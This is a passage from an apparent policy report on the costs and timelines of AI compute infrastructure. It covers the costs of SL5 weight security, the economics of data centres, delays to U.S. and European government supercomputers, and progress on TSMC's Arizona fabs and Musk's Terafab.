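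Planning may take longer than usual because few people have the necessary experience. *Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) used a systems analysis method to plan an AI data centre's defences against a state attacker, and found that refining the plan accurately required help from subject experts. If several companies sought SL5 at once, they would compete for the same specialists and for chips with the required protections.

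The most uncertain drawback is the effect on research. Engineers would have to test and sign code before running it near the weights, and could not copy data freely or bring phones into protected areas. Thiergart warns that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Of the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

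The task force hopes to limit this harm by applying its strictest rules only inside the weight enclaves. As AI agents do more of the research, some restrictions on people may matter less, because agents do not need to travel or work from home, but the cap on outgoing data could become a bigger obstacle. Nevo's pilot sites would help establish what the buildings and staff cost. They would show much less about how far SL5 would slow a company's research, because they would not train new models.

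## What AI data centres cost and how fast governments get them

Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre, before any extra cost for SL5. Epoch AI estimates that a typical commercial site whose computing equipment can draw 1 GW costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. An earlier version of its model, for a 100 MW site with older Nvidia servers, gave a figure of $10.8 million per megawatt.

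The site is hypothetical. Epoch AI assumes that a large American cloud company owns and runs it, fills it with servers that use Nvidia's GB200 chips, and powers it entirely from the grid. A site with its own gas turbines would probably cost more to build.

### How a purchase price becomes an annual cost

A data centre's owner pays for electricity every month, but buys chips once and uses them for years. To compare the two, Epoch AI multiplies each purchase price by a *capital recovery factor*, the share of the price that the owner has to earn back each year to recover its money and make a normal return. If an asset lasts n years and investors expect a yearly return of r, the formula is:

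capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

For example, a five-year life and a return of 6.4% give a factor of 0.24. Servers that cost $1 billion would then cost $240 million a year. Of this, $200 million is the price spread evenly over five years, and the other $40 million is the return on the money tied up in the servers. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Land does not wear out, so Epoch AI counts only what the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

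Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and 14% more electricity for cooling and other overheads. A 1 GW site would use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing roughly $590 million.

Servers and other computing equipment make up around 70% of the up-front cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that share holds for the 1 GW site, its up-front cost divides roughly as follows.

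| Item | Up-front cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $27 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $11 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

The figures for equipment and buildings are slightly too high, because they include money that would go to maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water. The up-front total happens to match the $38 billion per gigawatt implied by Amazon's plans for the American government. Bank of America puts computing equipment at 80% of the up-front cost, which would lower the total to about $36 billion.

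The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the owner replaces the chips after three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion.

A government can usually borrow more cheaply than a company, but this saves little on equipment that wears out so fast. If the required return fell from 6.4% to 4%, servers with a five-year life would cost only about 6% less per year. A public owner may also avoid some taxes, although Epoch AI already assumes that the commercial site pays no sales tax on its equipment and pays reduced property tax.

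### What $29.5 billion would buy

At $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request would pay for about 3.5 gigawatt-years of computing, which is 1 GW for three and a half years or 0.7 GW for five. The total falls to 2.3 gigawatt-years if the chips last three years and rises to 4.2 if they last seven.

Using the up-front price is closer to how governments budget, because the Pentagon would buy the equipment with cash. The money would buy a little under 0.8 GW, as in the earlier comparison with Amazon's plans. Over five years, that capacity would provide 3.9 gigawatt-years, more than under the annual method, mainly because the purchase price excludes electricity and the cost of capital. Electricity would add about $460 million a year. About $21 billion of the purchase would go on equipment that the Pentagon would later have to replace, which would mean setting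 aside about $4 billion a year if the equipment lasted five years, or $7 billion if it lasted three.

Neither calculation includes extra security. Thicker walls, shielding and guarded entrances mainly raise the cost of the building, which is the smaller part of the total cost. If a hardened building and its equipment cost twice as much as ordinary ones, the price of a 1 GW site would rise by about 30%, and the Pentagon could afford 0.6 GW. Special chips or shielded racks could add more, because they would raise the cost of the computing equipment.

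### What a year's delay costs

The Carnegie model covers a smaller site, but includes revenue as well as costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100 MW data centre over twelve years of operation in each of ten countries. They assume the owner is a large technology company that pays for the site out of its own profits and replaces the chips every four years. The company initially earns $10 an hour for each GB200 chip, and the chips are in use 70% of the time. The hourly price falls as newer chips appear.

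At the end of the twelve years, the model adds a final value for the business, equal to eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It discounts future cash flows by about 6% a year after inflation. On these assumptions, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

| Change to the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million |
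| Opens one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opens six months late | $353 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

Most of the cost of delay seems to come from the discount rate. At a 6% rate, moving every payment and receipt back by a year lowers their present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is close to the 5.5% loss in the model. A company that trains its own AI models could lose much more if a rival used the year to pull ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention this risk but do not estimate its cost separately.

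The estimate also depends on the chips arriving when the site can use them. At Epoch AI's prices, the computing equipment for 100 MW costs about $2.7 billion, so leaving it in a warehouse for a year would waste about $640 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this problem to grow as data centre owners commit to fixed delivery dates.

The comparison between delay and power prices applies better to the United States than to Britain, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much. If the effect of power prices grows in proportion to the price difference, paying British rather than American prices would cost a 100 MW site nearly $900 million over its life, about as much as opening 18 months late. A British government that wants commercial data centres therefore has good reason to worry about both power prices and delay.

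Revenue is the least certain part of the model. A 5% increase in the site's steady revenue raises its lifetime value by about 8.5%, so the ranking of the costs in the table is more reliable than the amounts. A ministry does not sell its computing time, so the dollar losses do not apply to it directly. It loses the work its staff could have done with the machine, which might be worth much more or much less.

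### How long sites take in different countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time to power for a 100 MW site in each of the ten countries, counting from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power.

| Country | Months from approval to first running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, before the effects of the war with Iran | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
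| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The estimates for most of the other five countries (Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India) are between two and three years. Each estimate averages the time for a site that starts on its own gas turbines and the time for one that waits for a grid connection. In the United States, a site with its own turbines takes about 18 months and one that waits for the grid takes about 30. Recent American projects had averaged 13 and 25 months respectively, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues added time because grid-connection queues have grown and because their data may over-represent unusually fast projects.

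The estimates for other countries are less certain. The one for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by the data centre operator Colt, with timelines of about three and a half years each. A Colt site in Mumbai reportedly took six years from the purchase of the land, so the date from which a timeline is counted can matter as much as the country. The estimates leave out early planning, and a site needs roughly another year to reach full capacity after its first chips start running. Even with permits and power arranged, a government that orders a 100 MW site in the United States should therefore expect to wait about three years for the full site.

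The grid is usually the largest obstacle. In 2023 a new source of power in the United States took an average of five years to connect, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Buyers in North America wait more than two years for large transformers, and sometimes five. Developers also submit speculative requests for power, which slow down the real ones. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of these requests when they have to pay.

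Better rules can shorten the wait for a grid connection. The Texas grid lets a new power plant connect before engineers have finished every upgrade to the transmission lines, and limits the plant's output when the lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, while five to seven is typical elsewhere in the United States. Data centres can help by drawing less power from the grid at busy times. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 GW of new data centres if the sites could do this only 1% of the time.

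### OpenAI's site at Abilene

OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips, with more than 200 MW of computing capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give both 13 and 16 months as the time to complete the first phase, both shorter than the 18 months they estimate for a typical American site with its own power.

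On 11 January 2025, the site's operator, Crusoe, applied for a permit to run ten gas turbines, and Texas regulators granted it eleven days later. Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana was also quick, with nearly 500 MW online within 18 months. Its developers obtained construction and air-quality permits in parallel.

These are among the best commercial results, so a public project would find them hard to match. Private companies also gain some of their speed by taking risks that a government would find hard to justify. At Colossus 1, for example, xAI ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits.

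### Equinox, Solstice and Lux

The U.S. government announced its own large AI supercomputers while chips were still being installed at the Abilene site. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the two companies would help build two supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Equinox would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, with construction starting immediately and delivery in 2026. Solstice would have 100,000 chips, about as many as Abilene had two months after the announcement. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, and that the department gave no cost for the project and no delivery date for Solstice.

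Equinox appears to have missed its first target. There seems to be no public announcement that either machine has entered service. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's undated page *Genesis Mission* describes both as "still in early stages of development". *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, from gentic news, suggests a later stage for Equinox, describing it as "now being stood up".

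Both machines belong to the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on 20 November 2026 that a third machine, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first of the programme's supercomputers to open. This is further evidence that Equinox was not yet in service.

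Lux was also late, opening almost 13 months after the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) announced it. The department had announced it the day before Equinox and promised to deploy it "in early 2026", at record speed, through a partnership with AMD. Lux has about 10,000 AMD chips and ranks 14th on the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that it is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD. The first phase at Abilene also took about 13 months, but it was a 147 MW site, enough for roughly seven times as many chips.

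Before these machines were ready, the U.S. Department of Energy arranged for Oracle to give researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips in its cloud. The department did not publish the number of chips, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap in computing power this filled. A public body can use such an arrangement to get computing power without waiting for its own building, at least for unclassified work.

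The plan for Solstice has also changed. It was originally planned as a 200 MW system that, together with Equinox, would reach up to 2,200 exaFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. By the time of the gentic news report, the plan was for Solstice to use Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, and reach 5,000 exaFLOPS on its own.

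### Who pays for the Genesis Mission

At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 200 MW machine would cost about $7.6 billion, and Equinox about $0.8 billion. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says it is unclear who is paying for Solstice and where it will be. The Energy Department describes the partnership as one of "shared investments and shared computing power", but its announcement does not specify who will own the chips or how the partners will divide the computing time. If Oracle or Nvidia pays for most of the machine, the government may control only part of it.

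The Genesis Mission's own funding was far too small for a machine of this size, at least at first. Lockwood argues that the mission began with no new money. In December 2025 the department presented $320 million of research spending as part of the mission, but some of this went to existing programmes. Lockwood understands that another $293 million, announced in March 2026, came from other research offices' budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

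That second sum was for research teams. According to U.S. Department of Energy slides, awards are $500,000 to $750,000 for nine-month projects and $6 million to $15 million for three-year ones. The largest award would buy less than half a megawatt of computing capacity at commercial prices.

By July 2026 the department had named the first 278 projects it would fund, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, cited more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Lockwood's criticism concerns the earlier, smaller sums, and Burt does not say how much of the $5 billion is new or how much is for hardware. Even the full amount would pay for only about two-thirds of Solstice at the commercial price.

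The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) also counted more than $800 million in support from its partners, including direct funding, cloud credits, access to AI models and company experts' time. Microsoft's share is $60 million, including $40 million in credits that researchers can spend over three years. Such support can help scientists do more work, but credits run out and do not add to the computers the laboratories own.

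### The European gigafactories

In June 2025, the month that Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories. The Commission was then planning up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each. In December it was still preparing the formal call for bids, which it then postponed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun by June 2026. The call opened in July, for up to seven sites.

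The Commission took 13 months to get from expressions of interest to a call for bids, about as long as the first phase at Abilene took to build. If a winning project had its permits and power arranged by January 2027, which would be quick, it would have its first chips between 2029 and mid-2030 on the Carnegie estimates, depending on the country. France might be faster, because it has identified four sites near power stations that can offer "almost immediate grid connection".

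European buyers can move faster when they need fewer partners. The French AI company Mistral invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026, while the Commission was still preparing its call. EuroHPC also continues to buy supercomputers in the ordinary way, and in September 2026 it chose the French state-owned company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for one called LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). That sum would buy perhaps 6,000 current chips at commercial prices, a small fraction of what a single gigafactory should hold.

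### What caused the delays

The AI gigafactories were delayed because the European Commission had to agree the procurement rules with many governments and needs private investors to supply about two-thirds of the funding. The delay came before anyone had chosen a site, so power and chip supply could not have caused it, though they may cause problems later.

The evidence on Equinox is much weaker, because the Energy Department has given no public explanation. A lack of power seems unlikely to be the main cause, since 10,000 chips need only about 20 MW. A general chip shortage is also an incomplete explanation, because Nvidia is a partner in the project and its customers at Abilene received about ten times as many chips in the second half of 2025. Nvidia might still have served larger customers first. The missing price and unclear division of costs suggest that the partners may have been slow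 to settle their contracts, but a problem with cooling equipment or construction could have had the same effect.

Solstice faces more possible obstacles. It needs ten times as much power as Equinox and several billion dollars in funding. The switch to Vera Rubin chips also means waiting, because they were not on sale when the department announced the machine. The public record does not show whether the partners changed the chips because the project was already late, or accepted a delay to get better ones.

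Part of the gap between governments and companies arises because governments announce projects earlier. A company usually announces a data centre once it has a permit, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Commission announced the gigafactories before it had sites, and the Energy Department announced Solstice without a price or a date. Counting from the announcement may therefore make governments look slower at construction than they are, but it fairly measures how long researchers wait for computing power that politicians have promised them.

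Faster permits and grid connections, which the Institute for Progress and Carnegie both recommend, would not have helped the gigafactories so far and would probably have helped Equinox only a little. They would matter more for a site as large as Solstice. The AI Arsenal has no approved funding, so money is its first obstacle, and power would probably be the next.

### How quickly owned chips age

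Chips usually lose their commercial value long before they stop working. In May 2026 the lowest advertised price for renting a GB200 chip without a long contract was $10.50 an hour. At about that price, a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think monthly revenue could fall to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year instead of every two years, which could push the price of older chips down faster.

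A public laboratory does not need to earn rental income from its machines, so it can keep them longer. The U.S. Department of Energy plans to run its Frontier supercomputer for a sixth year and to extend the life of its Perlmutter machine. The annual cost for such an owner is closer to the $7 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's seven-year case, provided its users can work on old hardware, which can often run simulations and small models. Intelligence agencies that want the newest commercial models are less able to rely on old hardware, as their chip shortage in 2026 showed.

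A delay leaves a machine more out of date when it opens only if the buyer has already committed to a type of chip. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a machine that opens a year late with its original chips has only 40% of the share of world capacity it would have had on time. Switching to a newer generation of chips can recover much of that lost share, as the revised figures for Solstice suggest, although chipmakers do not always count exaFLOPS in the same way. A government would therefore benefit from settling the funding, power and building first, and choosing the chips as late as its suppliers allow.

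Replacing a data centre's chips is unlikely to become much cheaper. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that computing performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at roughly the same rate, though they are very unsure. If this continues, an owner that replaces the chips in a 1 GW data centre every few years will get far more computing power each time, but will pay about as much as it did for the first set.

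## What chip plants cost, how long they take, and what stays abroad

A chip plant takes longer to build than a data centre. The Carnegie researchers expect an American data centre to run its first chips about two years after it has permits and power. TSMC took more than four years from announcing its first Arizona fab to making chips there in volume. Several other companies have postponed their American plants.

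### Promised and actual opening dates

The Congressional Research Service has tracked delays at plants that the CHIPS Act helps fund. The table combines that record with TSMC's latest date for its second fab, taken from Wallstreetcn's transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call.

| Plant | First promised start | Actual start or latest date | Reported reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
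| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Late 2024, after a warning that it would slip to 2025 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027, after a postponement to 2028 | Uncertain subsidies, then strong demand for AI chips |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as revised in December 2023 | Late subsidies |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, environmental review |
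| Amkor packaging plant, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site |

Some companies announced plants before they knew when the subsidies would arrive. The CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, but the Commerce Department did not sign its first preliminary agreement until December 2023 or announce its first final award until September 2024. In December 2023, Samsung postponed full-scale production at Taylor, and trade media reported that it was urging officials to pay faster. A month later, TSMC postponed its second fab and cited uncertainty about its award. Both companies were still waiting for a preliminary agreement, so they had a reason to emphasise the government's part in the delay.

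A shortage of skilled labour was the main problem at TSMC's first Arizona fab. In July 2023 the company said it could not find enough people who knew how to install chipmaking equipment. Local construction unions objected to its plan to bring workers from Taiwan. The two sides settled in December 2023, when TSMC reportedly agreed to support a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad. TSMC says the fab started high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, the year it had first promised.

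Intel attributed the longest delay in the table, four years in Ohio, to "broader market demand" and its own business needs. Demand can also speed up a project, and orders for AI chips led TSMC to bring its second fab forward from 2028. A subsidy lowers the cost of a plant, but a company may still wait for customers before finishing it.

Environmental rules caused fewer delays, partly because Congress exempted many of the funded projects from federal review in 2024. Micron's New York site still needed a review because the company planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. Construction there began in January 2026 and soon faced legal challenges. In Arizona, residents feared that industrial chemicals from Amkor's plant would get into reclaimed water. One media report links their opposition to Amkor's change of site, but the city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

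*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers all the funded projects. By April 2026 companies had completed 24 of the milestones that trigger payments. Of the 20 with a target date, 11 were late, although none missed a binding deadline. One company delayed two projects by two years so that it could add another elsewhere that would open sooner. GAO does not name the company, but Micron's New York plant was delayed by about as long.

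Most of the plants have yet to open. Of the 36 projects for which GAO lists expected completion dates, ten are due by the end of 2027, 13 in 2028 and 13 later. The list leaves out Intel's six projects, which the Commerce Department already counts as complete because Intel has spent enough money on them. The official figures therefore can't be used to judge progress at Intel's Ohio fab, which may not make a chip until 2030.

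### How much faster Taiwan builds

TSMC's schedules allow a fairly direct comparison between Taiwan and Arizona. On the October call its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. The second Arizona fab, which will make the same generation of chip, will have taken more than four and a half years from its announcement in December 2022.

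This comparison between Tainan and Arizona somewhat exaggerates the difference in building speed. The Tainan date is a forecast, and TSMC already has fabs and suppliers nearby. TSMC also chose to wait in Arizona. It finished the building for its second fab there in 2025 but planned to start moving in equipment only in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). That schedule would leave the building without production machines for at least nine months.

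Patel and colleagues describe three stages of construction. Builders first lay the foundations and put up the steel frame and outer walls. Other contractors then install the clean room and the systems that supply it with power, water and gases. Finally, engineers connect the chipmaking machines. TSMC directly hires separate contractors for each job, which avoids the cost of a general contractor. It brought three of its usual Taiwanese firms to Arizona to work alongside two American ones.

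Permits are one clear cause of the slower pace. They take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which also limits how long some approvals can take, so TSMC can plan around them. Experience should help reduce the other delays. TechPowerUp reports that TSMC has found reliable local contractors and aims to build its third Arizona fab almost as fast as it builds in Taiwan.

TSMC has not yet publicly promised such speed. It expects the third fab to start volume production by the end of the decade, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* gives a range of 2028 to 2030. Chen reports that equipment should start arriving in September 2027. If the third fab then takes about a year to reach volume production, as TSMC expects of the second, that production could start in late 2028.

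### Why costly construction adds less to the cost of a wafer

Patel and colleagues describe the Arizona fab as "many times more expensive" than Taiwanese ones because of particular construction and operating costs. This may be true of construction, but it can hardly be true of the whole plant, because most of the money goes on equipment, and a lithography machine costs about the same anywhere.

In TSMC's filing for its proposed Texas fab, equipment makes up $14 billion of the $22.6 billion cost, leaving $8.6 billion for the building and everything else. If the equipment cost the same in Taiwan but everything else cost a quarter as much, or about $2.2 billion, the whole plant would cost about $16.2 billion there. The Texas plant would then cost 40% more than the Taiwanese one.

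The gap in yearly costs is smaller still, because a building lasts much longer than the machines inside it. Multiplying each price by a capital recovery factor, the method Epoch AI uses for data centres, gives the yearly cost. At a 6.4% return, the factor is 0.24 for machines that last five years and 0.09 for a building that lasts twenty.

| Annual cost | Texas | Same fab in Taiwan (hypothetical) |
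|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Building | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $4.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

Quadrupling the construction cost thus raises the plant's annual cost by about 16%. If both fabs run at full capacity and have the same staff, power and material costs, the cost of a finished wafer will differ by less than 16%, because it also includes those costs.

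In practice they do not pay the same, and a new fab does not run at full capacity. TSMC's accounts suggest a much larger gap for now. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 66% in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce that margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years as more American fabs start up.

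Those figures suggest that chips cost roughly 60% more to make in TSMC's new overseas fabs than in Taiwan. More than 90% of the company's capacity is in Taiwan, so this estimate assumes the new fabs bring in a tenth of its revenue. To lower the company's margin by 2 points, their own margin would have to be about 20 points lower than in Taiwan. Chips that sell for $100 would then cost about $52 to make abroad and $32 in Taiwan. The gap would be wider if the overseas fabs bring in less than a tenth of revenue.

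This probably overstates the lasting disadvantage of making chips in Arizona. The overseas figure includes start-up costs at lines that are not yet full, and it also covers plants in other countries that make older, cheaper chips. But Pollard and Brown report that TSMC charges more for wafers from Arizona. If so, the difference in costs is larger than margins suggest. They also think prices there are unlikely to fall to Taiwan's level.

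The first calculation shows that high construction costs alone need not make American wafers uncompetitive. The second suggests that "modestly more" does not yet describe TSMC's overseas plants as a group. The company's forecast implies that these plants will reduce its profits for years, but according to Chen, the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

Buyers of AI chips can afford the extra cost of domestic production more easily than makers of cheap electronics. At Epoch AI's prices, a data centre spends about $54,000 on servers and networks for each AI chip. If the wafer accounts for $1,000 of this when it comes from Taiwan, paying 60% more for it would add $600, or about 1% of the cost of the computing equipment. Morris Chang's warning about uncompetitive costs therefore applies less to AI processors than to most other chips.

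### What Arizona makes now

Pollard and Brown's estimate of up to 24,000 wafers a month, or 2.3% of the world's advanced output, is for the first fab alone. The original plan in 2020 was for 20,000 a month by 2024, according to the Wikipedia article *TSMC Arizona*. PolicyRisk's supply-chain tracker entry *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, which relies on trade press reports, gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 a month.

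PolicyRisk also gives a target of 50,000 wafers a month for the second fab, which would roughly triple Arizona's output. TSMC's larger plan would add more, and according to NIST it grew in July 2026 to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December but gave no production date for it. President Trump gave the plan's total as $365 billion at the ceremony, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company corrected him and said its commitment had not changed.

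City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts the state's expected share of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips at around 30% once all the announced fabs are complete. TSMC has not set a completion date, and it is expanding faster in Taiwan, where Wei said it would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

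### How many data centres Arizona could supply

A single fab that made only AI processors could make a great many of them. The most it could supply depends on how many large processors fit on a wafer, how many of them work, and how much power a data centre needs for each finished chip.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's largest processors at close to 800 square millimetres. By area alone, a wafer would hold 88 of them, but its round edge and the gaps between processors reduce this to about 60.

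PolicyRisk gives the first fab's *yield*, the share of chips that work, as 92%. That figure probably reflects the small chips that Arizona made first, which Patel and colleagues put at around 100 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, a processor eight times as large has a 0.92⁸, or about 51%, chance of working, because all eight chip-sized areas must be free of defects.

The table uses both yields. Each of Nvidia's current AI chips contains two of these processors, and one gigawatt supports about half a million chips.

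| | 92% yield | 51% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Large processors a month, before defects | 1.44 million | 1.44 million |
| Working two-processor AI chips a month | 662,000 | 367,000 |
| Data centre capacity supplied a month | 1.3 GW | 0.7 GW |
| Data centre capacity supplied a year | 16 GW | 9 GW |

The true upper limit is probably between the two columns, because designers include spare circuits that let them sell processors with minor flaws. Even 9 GW a year would be nearly twice the capacity of one of the Institute for Progress's 5 GW clusters. This helps to explain how the main AI chip designers could meet their needs with about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers.

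In practice Arizona supplies far less, because AI companies share the fab with other customers. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products, according to GeekRadar. If those chips average 100 square millimetres, about 590 working ones fit on a wafer, and Apple's order takes about 14,000 wafers a month, more than half the fab's estimated output. Many of the chips may be smaller, which would reduce the number of wafers needed.

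If Apple does use 14,000 wafers, the remaining 10,000 could support at most 4 to 7 GW of data centres a year. AMD's server processors use some of these wafers, and AI servers also need ordinary processors and networking chips, which take up wafers too. A government that could redirect the whole fab in an emergency could therefore increase the supply of AI processors considerably, but fewer phones and other devices would be made. It would still need to get the processors packaged and obtain memory for them.

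### What the Arizona fab still needs from abroad

*Packaging.* TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and expects to open it by 2029. Until then, the wafers for Nvidia's chips generally have to cross the Pacific to be packaged before the chips can be used. Amkor's Arizona plant may open in 2028, but it may not be able to replace TSMC for the largest chips. Wei said TSMC was already producing packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and that he thought no other company could do so. TSMC is developing packages up to 14 times that area.

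TSMC has not announced which chips the Arizona packaging plant will handle, so some AI chips may still be packaged abroad after it opens. American research into alternatives has also suffered. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under the federal advanced packaging programme and had no detailed plan for restarting it.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, could become a tighter constraint than the fabs, since those companies' customers expect the shortage to last through 2027. The Congressional Research Service gives an opening date for only one American memory plant, which Micron is due to open in New York in 2030. It does not say whether the plant will make high-bandwidth memory. If the company GAO describes is Micron, some new American memory capacity will arrive before 2030. SK Hynix has a CHIPS Act award to package high-bandwidth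 memory in Indiana, but that alone would not remove the need for memory chips from South Korea.

The fab also relies on ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and there is no date for a substitute from an American company. The dependence will probably deepen, because TSMC plans to adopt a more powerful version from 2030. TSMC also reports that supplies of chipmaking equipment are tight, so a new American fab has to compete for machines with fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The fab can keep using machines it already has during a crisis, but only while it can get spare parts and skilled technicians.

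A fab uses chemicals and gases every day, so an interruption in their supply would stop production much sooner than a halt in deliveries of new machines. Patel and colleagues cite 2025 industry data showing that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not yet set up in Arizona. They add that the CHIPS Act has too little money to attract a complete supply chain. These imports come from many firms, so there is no single date for replacing them.

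Federal money has done little to change this so far. GAO counts 11 materials projects among the 49 that the Commerce Department had funded by July 2026. Seven of the 11 are recent awards, mainly for mines, metals and magnets. These may help other industries and other parts of the chip supply chain, but they don't supply the specialised chemicals that a fab uses.

Local suppliers can fail too. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona it relies on the industrial gas company Linde. An outage at Linde's facility in 2025 sent impure gases into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues cite a report that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

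TSMC develops new manufacturing processes in Taiwan and transfers them abroad later. It began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to do so in Arizona by the end of the decade. Its next process, A14, should enter volume production in 2028, but TSMC has set no date for producing it in Arizona.

Part of this delay is deliberate. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's parliament passed a law that bars TSMC from exporting its most advanced process and requires it to get government approval to invest abroad. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore leave Arizona with working fabs but no access to the engineers who develop the next generation of process technology. The fabs could keep making their existing types of chip for a time if they had enough materials.

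### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies want to avoid some of these dependencies by building their own plant. Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, would supply chips to both companies, including SpaceX's AI business (Yu, *Inside Terafab*, 2026). In August 2026 they chose a site in Grimes County, Texas, and committed an initial $16.8 billion. The plant would cover over 100 million square feet and employ at least 3,000 people (Evertiq, *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant*, 2026). The total cost could eventually reach $119 billion, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment*.

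Much of Terafab's output may be of little use to the largest training clusters. *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the plant will make chips for inference and for devices such as Tesla's robots and driverless cars. It would also supply data centres in space.

In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described Terafab as a proposed facility. The only published dates found for it, a 2027 target for test chips and a 2028 timeline for the project, come from *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026), an article on a local news site in North Carolina. That source is weak, and the dates look very optimistic. At the pace of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, a plant whose owners chose the site in August 2026 would open in about early 2031. TSMC also expects its proposed Texas fab to take until 2031.

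The initial budget of $16.8 billion also suggests a modest start, since it is about three-quarters of what TSMC expects to spend on its single Texas fab. A budget of $119 billion would pay for about five such fabs, but the companies have committed only $16.8 billion, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what they will build soon.

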